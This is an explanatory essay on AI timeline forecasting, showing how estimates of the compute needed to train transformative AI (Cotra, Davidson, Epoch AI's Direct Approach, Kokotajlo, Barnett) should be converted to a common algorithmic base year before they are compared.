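# Converting AI compute-requirement estimates to a common algorithmic base year

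## Effective compute and the year attached to it

Compute-based forecasting is a method for estimating when very capable AI will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projects the year when a developer could afford it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Other researchers have since published estimates. Each estimate assumes the algorithms of a particular year, and the years differ, so two figures in the same unit may not measure the same thing.

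Forecasters try to predict either transformative AI (TAI) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the base-year arithmetic is the same for both. TAI is AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that she makes this concrete as a tenfold speed-up in growth, with the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25 or so. AGI is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks.

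### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

In a training run, a developer feeds data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) until it performs well. The physical compute of the run is the number of FLOP the hardware performs. For language models, this is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word-pieces) in the training data. A model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

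The numbers grow so fast that people count them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites The New York Times's figures of 18 quintillion operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. That is a factor of about 50 million, or 7.7 OOM. The chip in the example above could have done GPT-1's operations in five hours. GPT-3, the leading model when Cotra wrote, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post on how her forecast fared.

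### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Physical compute alone does not determine how good a model is. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply there discuss company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the models within that limit advanced the frontier of capabilities, so Anthropic reached the frontier with at most about a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. Better training methods are the obvious candidate to explain the difference, though better data must account for some of it.

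Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the physical compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call an algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured this progress for image recognition. They trained well-known network designs from 2012 to 2019, stopped each run once it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012, and compared the FLOP used. The most efficient 2019 design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

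One can also reverse the definition and measure how much more capability the same compute produces in later years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both versions. Only the fixed-performance version is directly useful for comparing training requirements, because it gives a number by which one can divide a quantity of FLOP, whereas the fixed-compute version gives a gain in benchmark points.

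Effective compute combines the hardware and the algorithms in a single quantity. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the formula:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

Software efficiency is measured relative to a base year. Davidson illustrates this by saying that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, a run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025 amounts to 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of hardware, with better algorithms making a given fleet of chips comparable to a larger fleet that lacks those algorithms.

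Hernandez and Brown explain effective compute with a thought experiment. In it, the models of 2012 are scaled up with more compute, more parameters, enough extra data and a bit of tuning, but no new ideas, until they match the models of 2018. The compute this would have taken is the effective compute of the 2018 models, measured with 2012 algorithms. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the physical compute of the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between those years and efficiency 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this part of their work speculative, because nobody was going to run the experiment.

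Ho and colleagues write the year into the mathematics. In their model the effective number of parameters is N × exp(α(Y − Y₀)) and the effective amount of data is D × exp(β(Y − Y₀)). N and D are the actual quantities, Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and α and β are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of each. Since physical compute C is about 6ND, the two exponentials multiply:

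effective compute ≈ C × exp((α + β)(Y − Y₀))

In the reference year, called the base year, the exponent is zero and effective compute equals physical compute. Moving the base year later divides every effective-compute figure by the same constant but changes nothing about any actual model. The choice of base year is a choice of unit, so an effective-compute figure is incomplete unless its base year is stated.

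Effective-compute figures circulate as plain multiples, so it is easy to forget the years attached to them. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023, combining about a million-fold growth in physical compute with a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. They measure efficiency on text prediction. Hernandez and Brown's figure is 7.5 million for 2012 to 2018, with efficiency measured on image classifiers. Because the periods and tasks differ, the gap of more than three orders of magnitude doesn't show whether the two figures conflict.

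### The structure the forecasts share

Compute-based forecasts differ a great deal in how they arrive at their numbers, but nearly all of them have three parts.

1. A training requirement, T: the FLOP it would take to train TAI or AGI with base-year algorithms.
2. A projection of affordable physical compute for each future year. This is the money a developer would spend on one run times the FLOP that a dollar buys.
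3. A multiplier for better algorithms, which equals 1 in the base year and grows from there.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from 2023, has the most explicit version. TAI becomes achievable in year t when

A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

where I is investment in dollars, F is FLOP per dollar, and A is the algorithmic multiplier. I times F gives physical FLOP, and multiplying by A turns that into effective FLOP. Epoch AI draws the uncertain inputs from probability distributions and runs the calculation many times. The share of runs that satisfy the inequality in a given year is the probability of TAI by that year.

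Cotra's framework has the same structure under different headings. Epoch AI's 2022 summary divides it into two questions: how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 architectures and algorithms, and when somebody could afford that much. Algorithmic progress falls under the second question, along with chip prices and willingness to spend. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky describes the framework in terms of money. Training a model ten times the size of the human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, and the forecast date is when that falling cost meets the rising amount that AI labs can spend.

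Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps the product of software, FLOP per dollar and dollars, and adds feedback, so that each of the three grows faster as AI automates more research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) drops the single threshold and maps effective compute to the length of task an AI can complete, but it also uses a multiplier to convert training compute into effective compute.

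Dividing both sides of the inequality by A(t) gives a second form, in which physical compute must exceed T / A(t). The requirement now falls over time towards the available compute, instead of staying fixed while effective compute rises towards it. Both forms give the same date, provided the forecaster applies the multiplier to only one side.

The compute requirement T and the algorithmic progress multiplier A must share a base year. If T assumes 2020 algorithms, then A has to equal 1 in 2020. If A starts in 2023 instead, the forecast omits three years of progress. Using a 2023 requirement with a multiplier that starts in 2020 counts those three years twice.

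### A requirement without a year

Suppose algorithms became ten times more efficient between year A and year B, and three forecasters publish training compute requirements. All the numbers here are invented.

| Forecaster | Published requirement | Algorithms assumed | Requirement with year-B algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10^30 FLOP | year A | 10^29 FLOP |
| Ben | 10^29 FLOP | year B | 10^29 FLOP |
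| Cat | 10^30 FLOP | year B | 10^30 FLOP |

Converting estimates to a common year can bring forecasts closer together or move them further apart. Ann's and Ben's published figures differ by a factor of ten, but their estimates are identical after conversion. Ann and Cat published the same figure, but after conversion Cat's estimate is ten times Ann's.

The mistake also leads to wrong dates. Suppose the largest run anyone can afford in year B is slightly above 10^29 physical FLOP. A reader who compares that with Ann's published 10^30 will conclude that TAI still requires almost ten times as much compute as anyone can afford. By Ann's estimate, TAI has just become affordable, because each FLOP in year B achieves as much as ten in year A.

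Policy work uses the same calculation with chips in place of FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, and calculates that a model which needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024 (exactly threefold would give about 1,100). A limit of 5,000 chips would therefore have blocked that model in 2022 but not in 2024.

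### The comparison with constant dollars

A salary of $20,000 was worth more in 1980 than it is today, so economists compare salaries across years by restating them in the dollars of a single year. Effective FLOP similarly express compute in terms of the algorithms of a single year. Davidson explains in a footnote that 10^36 effective FLOP means the equivalent of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

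The comparison explains why the year matters better than it shows how reliable the conversion is. A statistical office prices a basket of goods each year, and its users broadly accept the contents. One area of computing has had something similar for algorithms. Hernandez and Brown reproduce a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems, which are optimisation tasks where some of the answers must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time the best commercial software needed to solve the whole set halved about every 13 months for 21 years. Cotra, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, calls the benchmark a "standard basket".

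Nobody has agreed on such a basket for AI, and the measured gain depends heavily on what goes into it. In Hernandez and Brown's data, machine translation became 61 times more efficient in three years. At the pace they found for image recognition, the gain over three years would have been less than fivefold. The gain also depends on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, far below estimates for large runs.

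A deeper difficulty is that nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody has observed a fall in the compute needed to train one. A price index, by contrast, can track bread because people bought bread in both years. Cotra pointed out that progress towards a transformative model has to come through proxies, such as improvements to image classifiers that happen to carry over, so she expected it to be slower than progress on the benchmarks.

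Hernandez and Brown give a reason to expect the opposite. Efficiency measurements start from the first system that managed a task, so they miss the progress that made the task possible at all. In Go, for example, they suggest that merely scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to the level of the champion program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and benchmark trends don't include that saving. If TAI is still ahead, much of the progress towards it may be of this unmeasured kind. Neither argument provides a number to use in the conversion, and they push the conversion factor in opposite directions.

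### Units or disagreement

When two forecasts of the training requirement differ by several orders of magnitude, some or all of the gap may come from a difference in units rather than real disagreement about what it takes to build TAI.

Estimates can differ widely even when they assume the same year's algorithms. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, all assuming 2020 algorithms. Applying a single conversion factor shifts the whole distribution down without changing its width in orders of magnitude.

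The size of the adjustment depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of that rate from threefold to 60-fold a year. In another invented example, one forecaster estimates a requirement of 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a second estimates 10^30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. At threefold a year, converting the first estimate to 2023 algorithms divides it by 27, or 1.4 OOM, which leaves about half of the original 3 OOM gap. At 60-fold a year, the conversion divides it by 216,000, or 5.3 OOM, and the forecaster who had looked more pessimistic by a factor of 1,000 becomes the more optimistic by a factor of about 200.

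## Finding the base year of each published estimate

In the invented examples above, each forecaster assumed the algorithms of one known year. But the author of a published estimate may state one year, rely on evidence from another, and start the multiplier for algorithmic progress in a third.

Three dates help identify an estimate's base year: the year the author attaches to the number, the year of the architectures and training results behind it, and the year in which the accompanying multiplier equals 1. If all three agree, that year is the base year. If they disagree, the date of the evidence is usually the best guide, because newer evidence would have produced a different number. The multiplier's year only shows how the forecaster went on to use the number.

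### Biological anchors

Cotra calls her numbers 2020 training computation requirements, and her derivation mostly supports that date. She starts by estimating that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, then assumes that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. The extra factor of ten is her judgement of how 2020 architectures compare with the brain.

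A model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, if it performed roughly as many FLOP per parameter as the large networks of the time. The training requirement then follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of horizons that training requires. Cotra based this rule on theory and on how existing models used data, with α close to 0.8. In a worked example, she sets K to 1,700.

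For a horizon of about nine hours, the central values give 10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra uses probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this case is lower, at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The year 2020 enters this calculation through F and through the data rule. A model with ten times the FLOP also has ten times the parameters, so it needs about six times as many horizons of data (10^0.8). One order of magnitude in F therefore becomes 1.8 orders of magnitude in the training requirement, which Cotra rounds to 2. The adjustment to F is a judgement about 2020 architectures, and it changes the result by almost a factor of 100.

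The data rule also reflects when it was chosen. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling law, which changed the recommended balance between model size and data. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* notes that under Chinchilla scaling, a model three times as large gets three times as much data. That corresponds to an exponent of 1, so a forecaster repeating Cotra's derivation two years later could well have started from a different rule.

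Cotra applies the formula to three ranges of horizon length, and adds three anchors that work differently:

- The genome anchor keeps F at 10^16 but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8. It assumes horizons of one to 32 years.
- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which is 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.
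- The evolution anchor starts from the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra puts this at 10^25 FLOP every second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Adjustment for the methods of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | About 3 OOM on total training compute |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% | 1 OOM on F, plus the data rule |
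| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 1 OOM on F, plus the data rule |
| Neural network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 1 OOM on F, plus the data rule |
| Neural network, long horizon (hours to decades) | 10^38 | 15% | 1 OOM on F, plus the data rule |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | No net change to the median |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any anchor predicts.

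The 2020 label matters more for some anchors than for others, as the last column of the table shows. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra added 3 OOM largely because the models of the time needed far more experience than a person does. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. More data-efficient models would have justified a smaller adjustment.

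The evolution anchor's median of 10^41, by contrast, hardly depends on the state of machine learning in 2020. Cotra saw fairly simple ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness, but she left the median at her estimate for evolution itself. The 10^41 is a 2020 figure mainly because her forecast applies algorithmic progress to it from that year, which lowers the median to about 10^36 by 2100.

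Cotra's estimate also depends on what companies had and hadn't done by July 2020. She reasoned that if a run the size of AlphaStar's, about 10^23 FLOP, were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and very little of the others. For later years, she expects more probability on low amounts of compute, possibly even below 10^23.

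#### The overall median

Other writers usually quote a single number for biological anchors. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's weights allow a rough check. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30%, so the overall median falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, whose own median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. This is approximate because the distributions overlap, but it is within about half an order of magnitude of 10^35.

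Epoch AI's summary of the framework gives slightly different inputs, with a median of 10^32 and a weight of 15% for the short-horizon anchor, and a median of 10^37 and a weight of 20% for the long-horizon anchor. Cotra's own document is the better source for these inputs. The choice barely affects the overall median, because it lies within the medium-horizon anchor either way.

Cotra's central estimate is about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. She uses "2020 algorithms" somewhat loosely to mean what researchers could have achieved starting from 2020 knowledge with roughly two to five years of trying. This allows for more algorithmic progress than running 2020 code on a bigger computer.

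### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's best guess for AGI is 10^36 FLOP. He started with Cotra's distribution for TAI, which has a median of about 10^35 FLOP, raised it by 1 OOM because automating all cognitive tasks is a higher bar, and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. His estimate also gives some independent support to the 10^35 figure for biological anchors.

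Davidson's 10^36 figure covers only training compute. He thinks that running a weaker model for longer could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOM, possibly more, but the figure doesn't include that reduction.

The 10^36 figure in Davidson's report assumes 2020 algorithms. Davidson also keeps Cotra's allowance of two to five years for experts in 2020 to experiment with the new quantity of compute and design a training run. The post that accompanied the draft report gives the same figure and year.

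The interactive tool's results page gives the median requirement as about 10^36 FLOP using 2022 algorithms. Epoch AI, which coded the tool, also uses "2022 FLOP" in its announcement, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Converting the figure from 2020 to 2022 algorithms should have made it smaller, but it is 10^36 for both years.

Davidson's alternative scenario also has two published base years. Because some people consider 10^36 too high, he also ran the model with a median of about 10^31. The post gives this median for 2020 algorithms, whereas Epoch AI describes the scenario's distribution in 2022 FLOP.

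Other details suggest that the project conflated the two years. The report weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020, but the post uses their value in 2022. Davidson also equates a 300-fold scale-up of the best AI at the time of writing with 10^27 effective FLOP. The largest run he mentions took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 2.5 × 10^24 that Epoch AI gives for Google's PaLM, a 2022 model. Multiplying the 3 × 10^24 physical FLOP by 300 gives about 10^27. Physical FLOP equal effective FLOP only in the base year, so his numbers, read literally, would put the base year at about 2022. They are too heavily rounded to be strong evidence.

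2020 is the better base year for comparing the 10^36 figure with other requirements, because the figure comes from Cotra's distribution and the step from TAI to AGI doesn't adjust it for two years of new algorithms. Anyone entering a different requirement into the tool should follow the tool's label and use a 2022 figure.

The conflict matters more if algorithms improve faster. Davidson assumes that the efficiency of AGI training algorithms doubles every 2.5 years, so a two-year difference in base year changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7, which is negligible next to the uncertainty in 10^36. If efficiency triples every year, the same two years change the estimate by a factor of nine, almost an order of magnitude.

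### Kokotajlo's lower requirement

In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about how the following five years of AI might go. He later explained that he had the biological anchors framework in mind, but with a median requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP instead of the framework's own median. The framework defines its requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, so 2020 is the natural base year for his figure.

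*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines the framework's first component as the compute needed to train AGI using 2020 algorithms. The explanation, most of which Kokotajlo wrote, also describes this requirement as the compute needed "given today's ideas". That phrase is harmless in a summary of a 2020 report, but the post is from 2023, so "today" could mean either year.

When Davidson's tool came out, Kokotajlo recommended replacing the default 10^36 with 3 × 10^29 to see a scenario like the one in his story. With that and two optional changes to other settings, the tool projected an explosive acceleration in mid-2028, about when he had expected it. But the tool's label specifies 2022 algorithms, and he entered his older number unchanged. On a strict reading, he should have lowered it first.

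This slip is tiny compared with the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude between Kokotajlo's and Davidson's requirements. Their derivations show that both assume 2020 algorithms, so converting them to another common base year would not narrow the gap.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates how much compute a language model would need for its scientific writing to be practically indistinguishable from a human scientist's. It makes no use of the brain. According to a guide to the method by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, the crucial assumption is that a model people can't tell apart from a human at some task is as good as a human at that task.

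The calculation uses the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the model's additional loss above E, and they shrink as N and D grow.

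The distance from perfect prediction also determines how quickly an ideal judge can spot the model. A poor model gives itself away within a few sentences, while a very good one produces so little evidence per token that the judge has to read a great deal. Epoch AI needs two more inputs to apply this to human judges, and took both from internal polls:

- The amount of text over which the model must be able to pass as human. The 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI chose this range with the length of a scientific paper in mind, which averages about 5,600 tokens by its estimate.
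- The slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The median is 53.

Epoch AI presents the resulting requirement as a chart of probabilities, but a reader can approximate the median from the central inputs. Dividing the middle of the text-length range, about 21,000 tokens, by 53 gives about 400 tokens for an ideal judge. To go from even odds to 90% certainty, the judge needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9), so the model's loss may exceed E by at most 2.2/400, or 0.0055. With Epoch AI's values for the scaling law, the model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 9 × 10^14 parameters and uses 2 × 10^18 tokens of data. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to about 10^34 FLOP.

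#### The rescaling by 5/7

Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound. Training a huge model to imitate human reasoning would work, on the method's assumptions, but someone may find a cheaper way to automate the same work. To turn the bound into something closer to a central estimate, Epoch AI compresses the distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run at the time:

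log10(new requirement) = 25 + (5/7) × (log10(old requirement) − 25)

The formula reduces a requirement 7 OOM above 10^25 to 5 OOM above it. It reduces the 10^34 calculated earlier to about 3 × 10^31.

Epoch AI also makes an adjustment in the other direction, shifting probability away from requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP because no training run so far had produced TAI. The original distribution is very wide, and the shift probably raises the median by about one order of magnitude (OOM). With both adjustments, the median is 10^32 FLOP, give or take an OOM. The approximation is sensitive to how much evidence counts as reliably telling the model apart. If one unit of evidence were enough instead of 2.2, the result would be about 1.6 OOM higher, even after the rescaling.

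The date on which a figure was taken from Epoch AI's interactive model also matters, because Epoch AI changed the model on 31 July 2023 to account for the upper bound. A requirement taken before then would have been a few orders of magnitude higher, with the same method and nominal base year, for reasons unrelated to algorithmic progress.

The order of conversion and rescaling also matters. Dividing the original requirement by ten before rescaling lowers the final figure only by a factor of 10^(5/7), or about 5, while dividing after rescaling lowers it by the full factor of ten. Epoch AI compares the rescaled figure with available effective compute, so the conversion should come after the rescaling.

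#### 2022 or 2023

Epoch AI's model has a base year of 2023, the year it was published. Epoch AI explains in a footnote that the requirement is the FLOP needed with 2023 algorithms, and it also defines the limit on future algorithmic progress relative to 2023.

The formula for algorithmic progress has a different starting point:

A(t) = 10^((t − 2022) × r)

Here r is the yearly gain in orders of magnitude. The formula leaves out the upper limit, which makes almost no difference in the early years. The multiplier equals 1 in 2022. At the default settings r is about 0.37, so the multiplier is about 2.3 in 2023. If the requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, the forecast counts the progress from 2022 to 2023 twice.

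The specification also gives its starting value for investment the subscript 2022 while describing it as the amount available in 2023. Those dates are consistent because the investment formula calculates each year's spending from the previous year's value, so the 2022 entry produces the 2023 budget. The algorithmic formula has no such offset, so the same explanation doesn't apply to its discrepancy.

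The evidence behind the requirement suggests a base year of 2022. The scaling law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, published in 2022, and does not reflect later improvements in architecture or data. The polls added opinions about human judges, which have no algorithmic year. Only the reference point of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, and it sets where the compression is centred but does not measure how efficient that year's algorithms were.

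The Direct Approach estimate is therefore labeled 2023, but its base year is 2022. The mismatch is one year of algorithmic progress, or a factor of about 2.3 at Epoch AI's own default rate. This error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate's median, but it is easy to correct and always shifts the forecast in the same direction.

Convergence Analysis reports that in 2024 Epoch AI researchers tried to reproduce the Chinchilla law and found inconsistencies in DeepMind's presented data. Better values for the law's constants could change the compute requirement, but its base year would not become 2024, because the law would still be based on the same models DeepMind trained.

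### Barnett's personal estimates

Matthew Barnett, who developed the Direct Approach with Tamay Besiroglu, has also given his own estimates, which differ from the model's output. Using similar reasoning, he first put his central estimate for TAI between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP using 2022 algorithms, with 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound.

Later, in 2023, he described a distribution centred on about 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. He had moved the Direct Approach distribution down by a few orders of magnitude because the method yields an upper bound. The median calculated above for the rescaled model is also about 10^32, but the two figures don't independently confirm each other, since both start from the same scaling law and were lowered for the same reason.

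Barnett is unusually careful about the base year. When another forecaster compared his estimate with the Full Takeoff Model, he pointed out that the model uses 2022 FLOP, while his estimate was in 2023 FLOP. He considered one 2023 FLOP equivalent to about two 2022 FLOP.

His factor of two makes his earlier and later figures almost the same. The midpoint of 10^30 to 10^35 on a logarithmic scale is 10^32.5. Dividing by two to express it with 2023 algorithms gives 10^32.2, which is indistinguishable from 10^32 at this level of precision. The change of base year explains more than half of the apparent small downward revision in the published numbers.

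The sensible base year for the later estimate is 2023, the year Barnett states, because he shifted the distribution by judgement with the 2023 unit explicitly in mind. Some doubt remains because the estimate, like the Direct Approach itself, rests on a scaling law from 2022.

### The base years side by side

In the table, the "year to use" is the year from which a reader should convert the figure when comparing it with other requirements.

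| Estimate | Target | Central requirement (FLOP) | Stated year | Year the method implies | Conflict | Year to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | TAI | About 10^35; anchor medians from 10^28 to 10^41 | 2020 | 2020, with two to five years of further work allowed | None | 2020 |
| Kokotajlo, within biological anchors | AGI | 3 × 10^29 | 2020, through the framework | 2020 | He entered it unchanged into a tool labelled 2022 | 2020 |
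| Full Takeoff Model | AGI | 10^36 | 2020 in the report, 2022 in the tool | 2020, through biological anchors | The same number has two labels | 2020 |
| Direct Approach | TAI | About 10^34 before adjustments, roughly 10^32 after | 2023 | 2022, through the Chinchilla law | The progress multiplier starts a year before the stated base year | 2022 |
| Barnett, first estimate | TAI | 10^30 to 10^35 | 2022 | 2022 | None | 2022 |
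| Barnett, later estimate | TAI | 10^32 | 2023 | 2022 for the scaling law, 2023 for the final judgement | Minor | 2023 |

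## Deciding what "the algorithms of a given year" includes

"2020 algorithms" can mean only the published methods or also labs' private ones, which may be more advanced. It can also mean the methods people used in 2020 or the better ones they could have built with what was known then. Forecasters can also disagree about whether to count better data as part of the algorithms, and about what it means for two models to perform equally well. Any of these choices can change a converted figure by a factor of about three, and some by much more.

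### Published or private methods

The leading developers' internal models are ahead of the ones they release. In November 2026 OpenAI published a graph showing how well its successive models predict text. As Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), it shows an internal model some way ahead of GPT-6.2. Part of that lead may come from a bigger training run, but if any of it comes from better methods, "2026 algorithms" means something different inside OpenAI than outside it.

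According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. This is only a rough proxy for the lag in methods. Models that fit on one card are small, which exaggerates the lag, but their developers can train on the outputs of frontier models, which hides some of it.

If the best private methods are one year ahead of published ones and efficiency triples every year, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP with published 2023 methods becomes about 3 × 10^31 FLOP with the best private 2023 methods. A constant lead doesn't affect the conversion factor between two years if both use the same definition, because the lead applies at both ends. Mixing the definitions can make the factor wrong. For example, converting from published 2020 methods to private 2023 methods covers four years of progress instead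 of three, so the factor is 81 instead of 27.

Private methods matter more for predicting an arrival date, since whoever trains the first transformative model will use their own. But outsiders can measure only published methods with any confidence. It seems best to define the unit by published methods and add the private lead as a separate, explicit adjustment.

### Methods as used or as adapted

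OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, the model was far too large for so little data. With DeepMind's constants for that law, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute.

The cheaper recipe needed no new invention. Researchers in 2020 could have found it by training enough models of different sizes and comparing them. Whether it counts as a 2020 method depends on the definition:

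- If "2020 algorithms" means the methods exactly as OpenAI used them, the better balance is later progress, and it belongs in the conversion factor.
- If it means what experts would have reached after years of experiments at the larger scale, as Cotra and Davidson intend, the better balance is already in the baseline. The 2020 requirement is then three times lower, and so is the conversion factor.

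Either definition gives the same 2023 figure if the forecaster uses it throughout. A forecaster who takes a requirement that assumes adapted methods and divides it by a factor based on methods as used gets a 2023 figure three times too low.

The allowance for experiments also needs a time limit. Two years of tuning for a larger run is fairly clear, but over five years it becomes hard to distinguish tuning from developing new algorithms.

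### Which ingredients count

Developers now build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The finished model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation each time it runs.

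An improvement in any of these can make a model better, but not every measure of efficiency registers it.

| Ingredient | Example of an improvement | Less compute for the same text prediction? | Less compute for the same benchmark score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformers, the design behind GPT-3, in place of recurrent networks | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | A rule that needs fewer training steps | Yes | Yes |
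| Model-to-data balance | Chinchilla's proportions | Yes | Yes |
| Data quality | Choosing educational pages over random web text | Perhaps a little | Often much more |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | No | Yes |
| Reasoning at run time | A longer chain of thought | No | Yes, at a higher running cost |

Data quality is the hardest to classify. Filtering text well takes clever methods, but it improves the input rather than the learning procedure. Davidson's framework treats software and compute as the inputs to AI development and doesn't model data. Suppose new methods reach an old benchmark score with 100 times less compute, and cleaner text accounts for a factor of ten. A forecaster who counts data quality as algorithmic divides the compute estimate by 100, while one who excludes it divides by ten and needs a separate forecast of data quality.

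Reinforcement learning during post-training also takes compute. If it takes as much as pretraining did, a forecaster who includes its benefits but counts only the pretraining FLOP makes the methods look twice as efficient as they are.

Reasoning at run time can change the requirement most. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely because it helps the model use longer outputs well. Harder tasks often need more steps however the model was trained, and the model must run those steps each time it does the task. The training requirement therefore depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. Davidson guesses that extra running time could save 1 to 3 OOM of training compute, which would reduce his 10^36 FLOP requirement to between 10^33 and 10^35 FLOP. A forecaster who counts this kind of reasoning should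 state a limit on the computation per task, because without one the training requirement has no definite value.

### What counts as the same performance

Measuring algorithmic progress means holding performance fixed, which requires choosing a measure of performance. The usual candidates are perplexity, benchmark scores and performance on economically useful tasks.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in the Chinchilla law, so the two measures always rank models in the same order on the same text. Ho and colleagues use per-token loss, so their rate of algorithmic progress applies to perplexity.

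There is a good case for this choice. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large corpus. Lorica adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

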